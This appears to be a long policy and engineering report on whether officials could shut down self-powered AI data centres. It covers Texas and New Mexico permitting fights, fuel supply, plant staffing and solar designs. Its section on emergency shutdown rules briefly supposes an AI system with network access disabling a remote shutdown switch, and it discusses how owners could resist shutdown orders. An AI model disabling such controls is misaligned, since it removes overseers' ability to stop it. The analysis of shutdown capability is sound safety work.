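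The utility may use the equipment during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that its operator has to cut off customers who normally have a guaranteed supply. The statute sets no minimum notice for this, and the utility need only confer with the customer where feasible. A separate, voluntary programme pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

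Another clause covers sites whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand but cannot export power to the grid. Once ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has used almost all its other reserves, it may tell the utility to make such a site either reduce its load or run its generators. Both responses relieve the grid, but a site that runs its generators can keep computing. The clause does not override emissions limits, so a site whose air permit restricts its generators might have to reduce its load instead.

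Texas lawmakers wrote these powers to manage electricity shortages, not for AI safety. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, from a peak of 86 GW in 2024. A House committee's analysis for the Texas Legislature adds that large users should share the burden of power cuts with households. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power in a winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept running. An official could not use any of these provisions to stop a dangerous AI system on a day when Texas had plenty of electricity.

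Texas Senate Bill 6's rules for large electricity users apply only to customers who request a new or expanded grid connection, so they don't cover off-grid sites. The law also gives the state's utility regulator a say when a large user sets up beside an existing power plant, and the regulator can require that user to reduce its load during certain events. But this covers only plants that were registered as stand-alone generators in September 2025. A developer who builds a new power plant and data centre together, with no grid connection, avoids both sets of rules.

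### How Texas extended its pause to self-powered sites

Governor Greg Abbott's August 2026 pause on grid connections had the same gap. He told ERCOT to audit data centres that wanted to connect and to refuse those that failed, so a developer with its own generators had no reason to wait for the result. In his next order, on 21 September, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, to issue no permits for data-centre projects until the audit was complete. That order appeared to be aimed at the gap, according to The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026).

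Gas generators need air permits whether or not they connect to the grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) notes that the order therefore applied to fully islanded projects, whose developers may have expected to escape the audit, and to separate companies building power plants for data centres. It did not affect plants that already had their permits.

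The order worked imperfectly even as a way to delay new projects. Foxhall reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (2026) that the campaign group Public Citizen accused the regulator of continuing to issue permits, but the regulator said it was complying. According to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*, the state suspended 17 more permits in October and shut down an automated portal that was still approving new ones.

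The regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after about eight weeks. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre in Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then, Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January. Developers are rushing to get permits before then, which makes sense if a permit protects them from a later pause.

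### Project Jupiter

New Mexico has delayed Project Jupiter, a self-powered campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI at Santa Teresa, near the Mexican border. Its developers first proposed two gas-fired power plants (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*). They then switched to fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The fuel cells still need a pipeline, and the plant needs an air permit.

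The pipeline company, Energy Transfer, wanted to build across state trust land. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused in March 2026 and again in July. By August the company had delayed the pipeline's expected opening from that month to February 2027, as KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reports. In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told the federal energy regulator that its review of the pipeline was inadequate because it ignored the data centre's own emissions. A dozen other states urged the regulator to speed up its approval.

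The air permit has been harder still to obtain. State officials moved the public hearing from October to September after Oracle met the governor, according to KSFR's *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused* (2026). On 23 August, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the proceeding at the request of New Energy Economy, an environmental group. The group argued that a hearing made no sense before the pipeline had its own approvals, according to KANW's *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (2026). The court let the proceeding resume on 17 September without giving its reasons, according to Bowling's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). By then the hearing officer had stepped down, so the state had to find another and set a new date.

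In October, newly released emails showed that updated modelling had doubled the estimated pollutant concentrations. Oracle then offered a design that would cut greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The new design required another technical review. Yucca Growth Infrastructure, which is building the power plant, waived its right to a decision by 23 November rather than risk a refusal, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. In early November, the company and the state jointly asked to cancel the hearing planned for 7 December, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s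 legal threats* (2026) reports that the permit was still under review in mid-November.

All this left Oracle with nearly complete data-centre buildings that had no electricity. When the company gave journalists a tour in October, the power plant site was empty apart from a truck carrying sample equipment, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Oracle estimated it would need 7,000 fuel cells. Deb Haaland, who becomes governor in January, has said she will pause large data-centre development on her first day.

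Private generation can increase the number of outsiders able to block a project during construction. Project Jupiter avoided the wait for a large grid connection, but generating its own power gave a land commissioner, a federal pipeline regulator, a state environment department and the courts a chance to delay it. Most of that influence will disappear once the plant has its permits and its gas, and none of these bodies has yet had to shut down computers that were already running.

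### xAI's power plant across the state line

A company can also choose which authorities it deals with, as xAI did when it put Colossus 2's computers in Tennessee and its power plant in Mississippi. Tennessee officials who wanted to shut down the generators would need help from Mississippi, although they could still act directly against the computers.

The plant is still subject to federal law after the move across the border. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other plaintiffs sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce its rules, alleging that the company runs turbines there without the required permits. The federal government tried to have the case dismissed, but a court refused on 19 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026). A plant can therefore face a legal challenge even when both the state and the federal government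 support it. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not order the turbines to stop.

Congress may soon give opponents less time. The same National Law Review round-up describes a permitting bill that would set deadlines for federal environmental reviews. The Senate advanced the bill in a procedural vote, 73 to 25, but its future in the House is uncertain.

### What could stop a running site within hours

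Most of the powers in these disputes concern permission to build. The table below shows how they could affect a site already running on its own power plant.

| Power | Who holds it | Effect on a running site | Could it work within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid disconnection | The utility or grid operator | Leaves the site on its own plant | Yes, but the computers can keep running |
| Pipeline and land-use approvals | Federal, state and local agencies | Little, once the site is built | No |
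| Air permit | The environmental regulator | May lead to fines or an order to stop the generators | Unlikely, because the owner can contest it |
| Court order | A judge, usually at someone's request | Can require the operator to stop | Possibly, if there is a legal ground |
| Building and fire codes | Local officials | May allow them to disconnect utility services | Possibly, but for hazards such as fires |
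| Closing a gas valve | The pipeline company | Stops gas generators once the remaining gas runs out | Physically yes, but the legal basis is unclear |

Courts can move quickly. On the night it halted Project Jupiter's air-permit proceeding, the New Mexico Supreme Court also suspended the state's approval of a well at the site. Water use had to stop immediately, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which had brought the case. But the group had already prepared its petition and could cite a specific water law. A judge would find it harder to act against an AI system on the first night of an emergency, when the evidence might be incomplete and it might be unclear whether the operator had broken any law.

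Emergency powers have a similar problem. Some local building codes let officials disconnect a building's utilities to remove an immediate danger to life or property. That power suits a fire or a gas leak, but an official would have to interpret it broadly to cover a program attacking computers in another state. The legal doubts about cutting grid power to a rogue system therefore apply to private generators too.

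If a court or government did issue a valid order, the police could enforce it by entering the site and having an electrician open the breakers, whoever owned the generators. But a utility could no longer cut the site's power without entering the building. Sending people to a remote campus and finding the right breakers takes longer, especially if the staff refuse to help.

Whether officials can stop a self-powered site depends more on the owner's attitude than on the site's source of power. If the owner agrees that a system is dangerous, officials may only need to telephone the site, so private generation matters mainly when the owner will not or cannot act. A company could also use its own power plant to resist the government while keeping full control of its AI, so an owner's independence from the state does not make the AI independent of its owner.

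### Whether a gas pipeline is easier to close

Self-powered sites are arguably easier for outsiders to stop, because a gas-fired campus may depend on a single pipeline, and closing that pipeline should harm fewer people than cutting power to part of a city. For example, KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) reports that Torrez, in his complaint about the federal review, wrote that Project Jupiter's pipeline has "no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter". He was making a point about emissions, but if the pipeline has no other purpose, closing it should leave no one else without gas.

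A large campus usually has its own power line, and the utility can open the breaker on that line without blacking out the neighbours, so the comparison with a city's grid is a little unfair. Closing a pipeline has a clearer advantage over cutting power to a smaller data centre that shares its supply line with homes or a hospital. Pipelines can be shared too. Energy Transfer is planning one of more than 500 miles from Texas to Phoenix, partly to serve data centres. Closing the main line would affect everyone along it, so an official would want a valve on the branch that serves the site.

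The more important difference is that a grid-supplied data centre can run on its diesel after the cut-off, while a gas-fired site whose developer had bought spare generators but no spare fuel would have only the gas left in the pipe beyond the closed valve. The gas-fired site might stop sooner, in which case self-supply would have made it easier to stop.

That advantage disappears if the site has another source of energy. Project Jupiter's developers have been negotiating with the local utility for backup power, so closing their pipeline might one day just switch the computers to the grid. The authorities would then have to cut off both supplies, and any stored fuel would still keep the site running for a while. They would also need legal grounds to close the valve. Pipeline companies close valves for leaks and repairs, but ordering them to do so because of what a customer's computers were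 doing would probably require new legislation.

### Rules that would apply whatever the power source

Governments could close some of these gaps with rules that apply to all large AI sites, whether or not they use the grid. They could start with disclosure, since an official cannot stop an AI system without knowing which buildings it is running in. Operators would report who owns and rents the computers, whether the computers train or run advanced models, which essential services depend on them, and what generators and fuel the site has.

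Texas's experience suggests that companies answer such questions more readily when something they want depends on it. As few as 28 per cent of data centres responded to a compulsory survey of their water use, according to The Texas Tribune. By early November, 93 per cent of companies had responded to an audit that held up grid connections and permits, FOX 7 Austin reports. The two groups may have differed, but the gap in response rates is large. The audit covered electricity, water, tax breaks and ownership, so officials would not learn what AI systems a site runs even if every company answered in full.

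Regulators could also require operators to test their shutdown procedures. In a drill, staff would stop selected halls by hand and show that neither the generators nor the software restarted them. Based on Thomas's revenue estimate, stopping a whole 1 GW site for an hour would cost about $1.1 million to $1.4 million in lost revenue. A drill could cost more if it interrupted a training run, but operators could schedule drills to avoid this. Tested procedures would be most valuable at off-grid sites, where a utility cannot cut the power from outside.

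Legislators could give a named official the power to stop fuel deliveries by pipeline and truck. This would be the closest equivalent to a grid disconnection for a site with its own plant. Quebec offers a partial precedent, although it works only for sites that use grid power. The province's public utility can make cryptocurrency miners reduce their demand to 5 per cent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The rule is meant to protect the electricity supply, but it singles out one type of computing for a fast cut-off.

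Finally, governments could review private power plants before approving them, to check that someone could shut the site down in an emergency. Air regulators have no expertise in AI, so another agency would have to judge the shutdown plan. Texas has already held back environmental permits for reasons other than pollution. According to National Law Review, the stated reason for the September order was the state's need for information rather than any specific effect on air or water. Such a review would still miss plants that already have permits, unless the law also applied to existing sites.

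An official who can stop any AI data centre on safety grounds could abuse that power to punish a company or silence a service. Abbott ordered his pauses during a re-election campaign, when many Texans were angry about data centres, though the pauses were not this kind of abuse. Lawmakers could limit the risk by defining what counts as an emergency, making orders expire after a few days and requiring a court to review each one. In the most urgent cases, the court would have to review the order after it took effect, so some risk would remain.

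A shutdown could also harm people who have nothing to do with the dangerous system, because hospitals, banks and telephone networks may use computers in the same building. Operators could keep essential services on separate circuits so that staff could cut power to one hall and leave the rest running, but this would be expensive at sites where cloud companies move work freely between machines. Without separate circuits, officials would have to weigh the harm of a shutdown against the harm of waiting.

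A remote shutdown switch for officials would give attackers a target. The Triton malware has attacked the safety systems of an industrial plant, which shut down equipment before an accident. A hostile government that took over a shutdown network could stop many data centres at once, and an AI system with access to the network might disable it. Hand-operated controls avoid most of this danger, but they are slower and need a cooperative person on site, so they work poorly when the owner refuses to act. In that case, a valve or breaker outside the fence that a utility or pipeline worker operates by hand looks like a better compromise than a remote switch.

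Companies might also respond to strict rules by building elsewhere. A federal law would apply in every state, but companies could still move abroad, and a government would have little control over computers in another country without an international agreement. But a company cannot move an existing campus during an emergency, and building a new one takes a year or more. The number of companies that would leave probably depends on how much the rules cost them. A long permit delay can cost a developer billions of dollars, while disclosure and an annual drill would cost far less.

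## What a gas-powered site still needs from people

A data centre with its own gas plant does not need an electricity utility, but it still needs people to deliver its fuel, watch its generators and repair them. If those people stopped work, some effects would come much sooner than others. A gas supply can fail within minutes, whereas a new engine can run for more than two years before its first overhaul.

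One example is Vantage VA2 in Sterling, Virginia, which Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes as a fully off-grid site with 96 MW of IT capacity. Eight 16.5 MW gas turbines, supplied by an underground pipeline, provide its normal power, and 51 diesel generators provide backup. The turbines have been in normal operation since April 2024, according to the *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA)* (2026), a review of the site's emissions by Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality. The site's owner, Vantage Data Centers, is still waiting for Dominion to upgrade its transmission lines so that the site can join the grid.

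The plant has spare turbines. In 2025 its eight turbines ran for a total of 47,768 hours, or about 6,000 hours each, so on average five or six were running at a time. The plant's average output cannot have exceeded 90 MW, and was probably lower, because operators of an isolated plant usually run each turbine below its limit to leave room for a sudden rise in demand. VA2 should therefore be able to keep running if it loses one or two turbines.

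### The July 2026 failure

On 16 July 2026 the site lost its gas power for about a day. Vantage confirmed that it ran its backup generators for almost 24 hours because of a "power failure" (Williams, 2026, *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). Axios adds that something knocked the gas turbines offline, but neither account gives a cause or names the people who repaired the plant.

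Since the site normally has spare turbines, the most likely cause is a fault in something they share, such as the gas supply, the control system or the switchgear that collects their output. Several turbines could also have broken down separately, but they would rarely do so on the same day. Depending on where the shared fault was, Vantage would have needed its own technicians, the turbine maker or the pipeline company to fix it.

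Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the American grid at about 99.93 per cent, or roughly six hours without power a year. VA2's plant was down for about four times that long in a single failure, though the diesel generators kept the site supplied. One incident is weak evidence of how reliable such plants are in general.

The diesel fleet is large enough to replace the turbines completely, but fuel limits how long it could do so. Forty-nine of the engines are emergency generators with a combined output of about 135 MW, and the other two only start the turbines. The site's air permit (Virginia DEQ, 2023) allows the diesel engines to burn a combined 685,325 gallons in any 365 days. The permit's figures for nitrogen oxides imply that a gallon produces about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If the site needed 90 MW, it would burn about 154,000 gallons a day, or 17 loads of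 a 9,000-gallon road tanker, and use up the year's allowance in a little over four days.

An operator could exceed that limit and keep its generators running. In June 2025 a Microsoft data centre in nearby Leesburg ran 62 emergency engines for seven days after a substation failed, according to CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026). The site exceeded its emissions limits, and the state fined it nearly $2.5 million. By Thomas's estimate, a 100 MW AI data centre brings in more revenue than that in a day. During the failure at VA2, DEQ's director told a neighbour that his department had no authority to stop the generators. In a long outage, how long the generators ran would therefore probably depend more on the tanker drivers than on the permit.

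The failure became public after that neighbour, Greg Pirio, complained about noise and fumes. When a large grid-supplied site loses power, the utility can see the drop in demand. An off-grid plant can fail without any change on the public network, so officials may have to learn of it from the operator or neighbours.

Equipment failures also affect sites that use the grid. Axios mentions reports that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The campus gets most of its electricity from the grid, so a data centre evidently needs a repair crew whatever its source of power, and one with its own plant has more equipment that can break.

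### How much gas a site burns

A gas plant uses far more fuel than a site could easily keep in reserve. The Nexus Hubbard campus's gas contract, which covers about 750 MW of engines, is for 150 million cubic feet a day, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The daily need per 100 MW is therefore:

150 million cubic feet × (100 MW ÷ 750 MW) = 20 million cubic feet

VA2's permit gives a similar result. Each turbine can burn 161 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas an hour, and a cubic foot of gas contains a little over 1,000 Btu. At full output, the eight turbines would burn about 30 million cubic feet a day to produce 132 MW, or about 23 million for every 100 MW. This is more than at Nexus Hubbard because the turbines convert less of the fuel's energy into electricity than Nexus Hubbard's engines do.

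Cooling gas until it becomes liquid shrinks it to about one six-hundredth of its volume, but a day's supply for 100 MW still fills about 240,000 gallons, or 24 road tankers of 10,000 gallons each. A 1 GW plant relying on such deliveries would need a tanker every six minutes. VoltaGrid, which builds and runs power plants for data centres, trucks compressed gas to sites whose pipelines are not ready. This can keep an early phase running, but it is a poor substitute for a pipeline at a giant campus.

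The gas already in a pipeline does not last long either. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe applied to build a 16-inch line to the campus's gas plant. At 800 pounds per square inch, a typical pressure for a large gas line, each mile of it would hold less than ten minutes' supply for a 350 MW plant. The plant could not use all of that gas, because the pressure would soon fall too low to run the machines.

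Developers can reduce the risk of losing their gas supply by connecting to a second pipeline, storing liquefied gas or buying generators that also burn another fuel. They can also pay for firm delivery, which entitles them to up to a fixed amount of gas each day. Under a cheaper interruptible contract, the pipeline company can cut deliveries when capacity runs short. Even firm delivery depends on the pipeline company having gas to deliver and working equipment.

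### From the well to the turbine

Several groups of workers handle the gas before it reaches a data centre, and most of them never see the site they are supplying.

| Stage | Work that people do | Typical employer |
|---|---|---|
| Gas well | Drill the well, maintain it and keep water and ice from blocking it | Oil and gas producers and their contractors |
| Processing plant | Remove water, impurities and heavier fuels | Gas-processing companies |
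| Long-distance pipeline | Run the compressors, balance the flow and repair leaks | Pipeline companies such as Energy Transfer |
| Branch line to the site | Maintain the valves, meters and pressure controls | The pipeline company, or a developer with its own line |
| On-site plant | Operate and repair the generators | The data centre's owner, or a power company such as VoltaGrid |

A mistake early in this chain can affect generators hundreds of miles away. Holbrook and colleagues note that an engine may have to reduce its output if the gas's composition moves outside the range it can burn. A site may also need its own compressors to raise the gas pressure, which gives its staff more machines to maintain.

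An off-grid site can still depend on the public grid through its fuel supply. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so pipelines need compressors along the route. Many compressors burn gas from the pipeline and can run through a power cut, but others have electric motors. Wells and processing plants often use grid electricity too, for pumps, controls and heating.

During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power stations failed and utilities cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of those customers were gas producers and processors, so gas supplies fell further, and some power stations then ran short of fuel. Frozen equipment reduced the gas supply more than the power cuts did, but the cuts made the shortage worse, which is probably why Texas's 2025 shutoff rule exempts natural gas facilities.

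How much a grid failure threatens a site's gas supply depends on the pipeline route. A site near a large gas field may need few compressors between the well and its turbines, and if they all burn gas, a grid failure might not affect its fuel supply. A site at the end of a long pipeline with electric compressors could lose its fuel during a blackout. In either case, the pipeline's dependence on the grid would not help an official stop a single data centre, because cutting power to a compressor station would affect every customer further along the pipe.

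### Keeping the machines running

Gas engines wear out with use, so operators schedule overhauls by running hours. Holbrook and colleagues cite an example from the manufacturer Caterpillar in which an engine needs a top-end overhaul, which covers its upper parts, every 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 8,000 running hours a year, the first top-end overhaul is due after two and a half years and the major one after ten.

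The 500-plus engines at OpenAI's Shackelford County campus come from another maker, Jenbacher, so Caterpillar's intervals give only a rough idea of the work there. For a fleet of 500 engines the calculation is:

500 engines × 8,000 hours a year ÷ 20,000 hours per overhaul = 200 overhauls a year

That is about four a week. If every fourth overhaul is a major one, about 50 of the 200 will be major. Some Jenbacher models need major work after 60,000 hours instead, which would raise that number to about 67. This assumes the operator spreads the work evenly. Engines that start together reach 20,000 hours together, so the operator of a new campus has to overhaul some of them early or face hundreds of jobs within a few months.

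Between overhauls, mechanics must change oil, filters and spark plugs and fix breakdowns. The site also needs a steady supply of parts, which is harder to secure when many data centres buy similar machines at once. Using identical engines helps with supply, because spare parts fit all of them and a crew can take parts from one engine to repair another.

Turbines are fewer and larger, so each repair takes more capacity offline. If VA2's turbines kept up their 2025 pace, each had probably run for between 13,000 and 14,000 hours by the July failure. Manufacturers often service small turbines by swapping the core for a refurbished one and overhauling the old core at a factory, so the owner still needs the factory even though a local crew can do the swap.

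VA2's permit requires someone to check the turbines' monitoring equipment at least once on every day they run, and an alarm must alert the operators when a machine runs outside its recommended range. The supplier must certify the quality of each diesel delivery. The turbines also need an ammonia solution, which the plant injects into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides.

The law requires some of these tasks, but the machines can run without them. In 2025 the turbines ran for 637 combined hours without their full pollution controls, presumably while they were starting, stopping or running at low output. If ammonia deliveries ended, Vantage would break its permit, but the turbines could keep running. A loss of gas or a failed bearing would stop a turbine even if the owner were willing to break the rules.

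### How many people a plant needs

Running a gas plant takes far fewer people than building one. Holbrook and colleagues report that construction of the 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio needed close to 1,000 workers at its peak, and that the 546 MW Palomar plant in California needed 283. Large gas plants commonly run with a permanent staff of a few dozen and bring in contractors for major repairs.

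The staff cannot be much smaller because some posts need someone on duty day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each of these posts takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about five allowing for holidays and training. A plant with two operators always on duty therefore needs about ten operators. Remote monitoring can reduce that number, but someone must still be close enough to respond when a machine breaks.

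A fleet of small engines needs more mechanics. If each of the 200 overhauls takes three people one week, that is 600 person-weeks of work a year, or about 13 full-time mechanics, not counting routine servicing or breakdowns. On these assumptions, even a very large engine plant would need only dozens of workers on site, although many more people would be making its parts and producing its gas.

If the whole crew left, the plant would probably not stop that day. Automatic controls can start and stop generators and share the load between them. But when a control system detects a fault, it usually shuts down the affected machine, and someone has to find the problem before restarting the machine. The site would lose its generators one by one until it had too few to supply all its computers. An operator could delay this by switching off some computers. The site could also lose all power much sooner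 if a shared system failed, as one may have done at VA2.

Some manufacturers are trying to reduce the work. Enchanted Rock builds small generators around engines derived from truck engines, which makes them easier to maintain than a conventional turbine. Bloom Energy hires and trains its own staff to install and maintain its fuel cells, so the work passes from the data centre's owner to Bloom's employees.

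### Why an isolated plant is harder to run

An isolated plant has to match its output to the computers' demand at every moment. American generators normally turn at a speed that produces alternating current at 60 hertz (cycles per second). They speed up when demand falls suddenly and slow down when it jumps, and the frequency rises or falls with their speed. If the frequency moves too far from 60 hertz, protective equipment disconnects the generators to prevent damage.

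On the public grid, thousands of generators share the effect of a sudden change in load. When almost 3,000 MW of data-centre load dropped out in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, the frequency of the whole eastern grid rose only to almost 60.1 hertz, according to kilovar1959's *Three Points on One Interconnection*, a blog post with readings from two home monitors.

A small plant has much less spinning weight to steady it. How fast its frequency begins to change follows from a standard formula:

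change in hertz per second = 60 × power imbalance ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

A hypothetical island has six turbines the size of VA2's. Each stores enough energy in its rotation to supply its full output for three seconds, so together they hold about 300 megawatt-seconds. If the computers suddenly drew 20 MW less, the frequency would start to rise by 2 hertz per second, whereas the same change on the eastern grid would go unnoticed. The turbines' controls or a battery would have to respond within about a second to keep the island's machines from disconnecting.

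AI computers often cause swings of this size. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and their demand for power rises and falls together. At xAI's Colossus 1, according to Holbrook and colleagues, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The repeated jolts twisted the shafts of the turbines and generators and shortened their lives. xAI then installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. The batteries protect the turbines, but they also need maintenance and replacement parts.

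Turbines that meet modern pollution limits keep emissions low only above about half of full output, or about 35 per cent with upgrades. If the computers' demand drops too far, the controls have to change how the fuel burns, and pollution rises sharply. The operator can avoid this by running fewer turbines at higher output, but that leaves less spare capacity to meet a sudden rise in demand.

Short circuits are also easier to handle with a grid connection. A damaged cable can draw a huge current, which trips a breaker that cuts off that part of the network. A grid supplies plenty of current to trip the breaker, but an isolated plant has to produce its own. Engines and turbines can briefly deliver five to ten times their normal current, so gas plants cope fairly well. Fuel cells and batteries connect through electronics that limit the surge to at most about twice the normal current, which may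 be too little to trip an ordinary breaker.

Project Jupiter's fuel cells will have to handle sudden changes in load on a scale that nobody has tried. Fuel cells adjust their output slowly, so Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which can release a burst of power almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that 2.45 GW of fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW at the largest existing installation. The estimate rests on industry contacts rather than published plans, but even a figure several times lower would far exceed anything engineers have tested.

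Restarting an isolated plant after a complete shutdown also takes more work. A grid customer can usually close a breaker and draw power again. At VA2, the crew would use the two special diesel engines to start a turbine, then add turbines and computers in steps so that no new load overwhelmed the machines already running.

### What takes the utility's place

A utility buys fuel, employs plant crews, keeps spare capacity and holds the frequency steady for its customers. A company that leaves the grid has to arrange all of this itself, with a gas contract, a plant crew and a supply of parts.

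A company that runs its own gas-powered site also has fewer backup suppliers. If its only gas pipeline fails, it has to rely on stored fuel and what trucks can bring, whereas a grid operator can turn to nuclear, wind and hydroelectric plants.

A data-centre company can hand much of the work to a specialist. VoltaGrid, for example, promises a set amount of power and a minimum level of reliability under long-term contracts, much as a utility would. In February 2025 Vantage agreed with VoltaGrid to install more than 1 GW of generation at Vantage's North American sites, and Vantage has since reserved another 400 MW from Liberty Power Innovations. At such sites, the people who know how to run the generators may not work for the data centre's owner or for the AI developer that rents the computers. An official who needed the site shut down safely would have one more company to call, whose staff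 could also refuse to keep the site running.

When VA2 finally joins the grid, Vantage will be able to cancel its gas contract and do without the turbine crew.

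## Whether solar, nuclear or orbital power reduces that need

Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, and a nuclear reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel. Either could power a data centre without the constant fuel supply that a gas plant needs. The case is strongest for solar panels and batteries because they have few moving parts and companies can already buy them in large quantities.

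### How large an off-grid solar site must be

An off-grid solar data centre runs on its panels by day, when it also charges the batteries that carry it through the night. Its size depends on bad weather. The blogger Austin Vernon (2024), in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, worked through a hypothetical 100 MW site, which uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day:

panels needed (MW) = 2,400 MWh ÷ output of 1 MW of panels on the design day

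The design day is the gloomiest day on which the panels must carry the whole load. In Yuma, Arizona, Vernon's results imply that 1 MW of panels produces about 1.35 MWh on the worst day of the year, so a site without generators needs 1,773 MW of panels. If diesel generators help on the gloomiest days, each MW of panels produces about 4.56 MWh on the design day, and the site needs 526 MW. Both designs have 18 hours of battery storage. In cloudier San Antonio, the site needs 4,216 MW without generators and 851 MW with them.

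Vernon says the generators would supply about 1 per cent of the year's electricity. That is 8,760 MWh, which would take about 70 tanker loads of diesel a year at the fuel consumption implied by VA2's permit. A site of the same size running on trucked liquefied gas would need 24 loads a day. The 1 per cent is doubtful because Vernon's published code calculates it from what 100 MW of panels would produce on the gloomy days, instead of from the shortfall the generators have to fill. Even if the true share were five times higher, the site would need about one load a day on average, and it could store much of the diesel in advance.

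A more detailed study, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), supports the general scale of his estimate. It models solar sites with no generators but allows them to fall short of full power in 1 per cent of hours, about 88 hours a year. At its example site in Albuquerque, with 100,000 AI chips, the panels' peak output is about 8 times the load. Vernon's two designs for Yuma have panels rated at about 5 and 18 times the load. The comparison is rough because the cities differ, but it suggests that much of the extra capacity in his larger design serves only the few worst days.

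Average sunshine is a poor guide to the cost of solar power. Newkirk and colleagues compare a site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that receives about the same sunlight over a year. Electricity costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the Californian one, which gets much less sun during its worst five-day stretch. They also find that a typical year's weather leaves out the worst cloudy spells, so a site designed for a typical year may miss its reliability target in a bad one.

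Solar-powered sites need a lot of land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW design with about five million panels covering 19.7 square miles, nearly the area of Manhattan. The site would still get about a tenth of its electricity from gas, to save on batteries.

### Whether solar sites can do without generators

An owner may have a commercial reason to leave out the generators, which would also end the last fuel deliveries. Vernon puts the cost of generators at about $800 per kilowatt and that of a complete data centre, including its servers, at about $40,000 per kilowatt. For $400 per kilowatt, half the price of the generators, an owner could instead buy 1 per cent more computing capacity and slow the computers on the 10 to 20 days a year when sunlight runs short. pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power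 data centers used for training AI models* (2024) describes a white paper that also suggested AI training might make generators unnecessary.

Longer storage is another option. In March 2026 the developer Crusoe announced an agreement for 12,000 MWh of iron-air batteries, enough to run a 100 MW site for five days. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns to power a 1 GW site through the darker seasons. That would avoid fuel deliveries, but the equipment that makes the hydrogen and turns it back into electricity would need its own maintenance crew.

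Solar may be commercially attractive despite its size. Newkirk and colleagues find that solar is the cheapest of their options in 85 per cent of American locations once they count the value of starting early. But they assume that a gas plant takes four years and a solar plant two. If a gas plant takes three years, solar's share falls to about 55 per cent, and some developers have had gas plants running much sooner. This probably helps explain why developers are mostly ordering gas equipment.

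### What wears out at a solar site

A solar site would take a long time to fail from age alone. Newkirk and colleagues assume that panels lose 1 per cent of their output in the first year and 0.55 per cent each year after that, which leaves about 94 per cent after ten years and 86 per cent after 25. They replace the batteries after 13 years, when the old ones still hold about 89 per cent of their original capacity. The battery figure is less certain, because no large installation of this type has run for that long.

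Dust also reduces output, and in a desert it can build up for months between rains. A site whose peak output is eight times what it needs discards most of its midday power in summer, so dirty panels would matter little then, but they would matter in a cloudy winter week, when the site has no spare power. Individual panel failures would have little effect. If one in a thousand of Reinhardt's five million panels failed each year, the site would lose 5,000 panels a year but only 0.1 per cent of its output.

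The electronics are a greater concern. Panels and batteries produce direct current, but most data centres distribute alternating current, so a site needs inverters to convert it. Many inverters at solar farms are "grid-following", meaning they measure the grid's voltage and match it. Off the grid there is nothing to match, so some inverters must be "grid-forming" and set the voltage and frequency themselves. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated a 300 MW AI site on solar and batteries. Voltage and frequency stayed within tight limits both when all the inverters were grid-forming and when about a seventh were grid-following.

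A simulation cannot show how often real inverters break or how a fault spreads between them. Reinhardt notes that electrical disturbances have caused problems at large solar farms in California, Texas and Australia, and that the software for running an off-grid AI site reliably did not yet exist. He works for a company that wants to supply such software, but he advocates off-grid solar, so he has little reason to exaggerate its problems.

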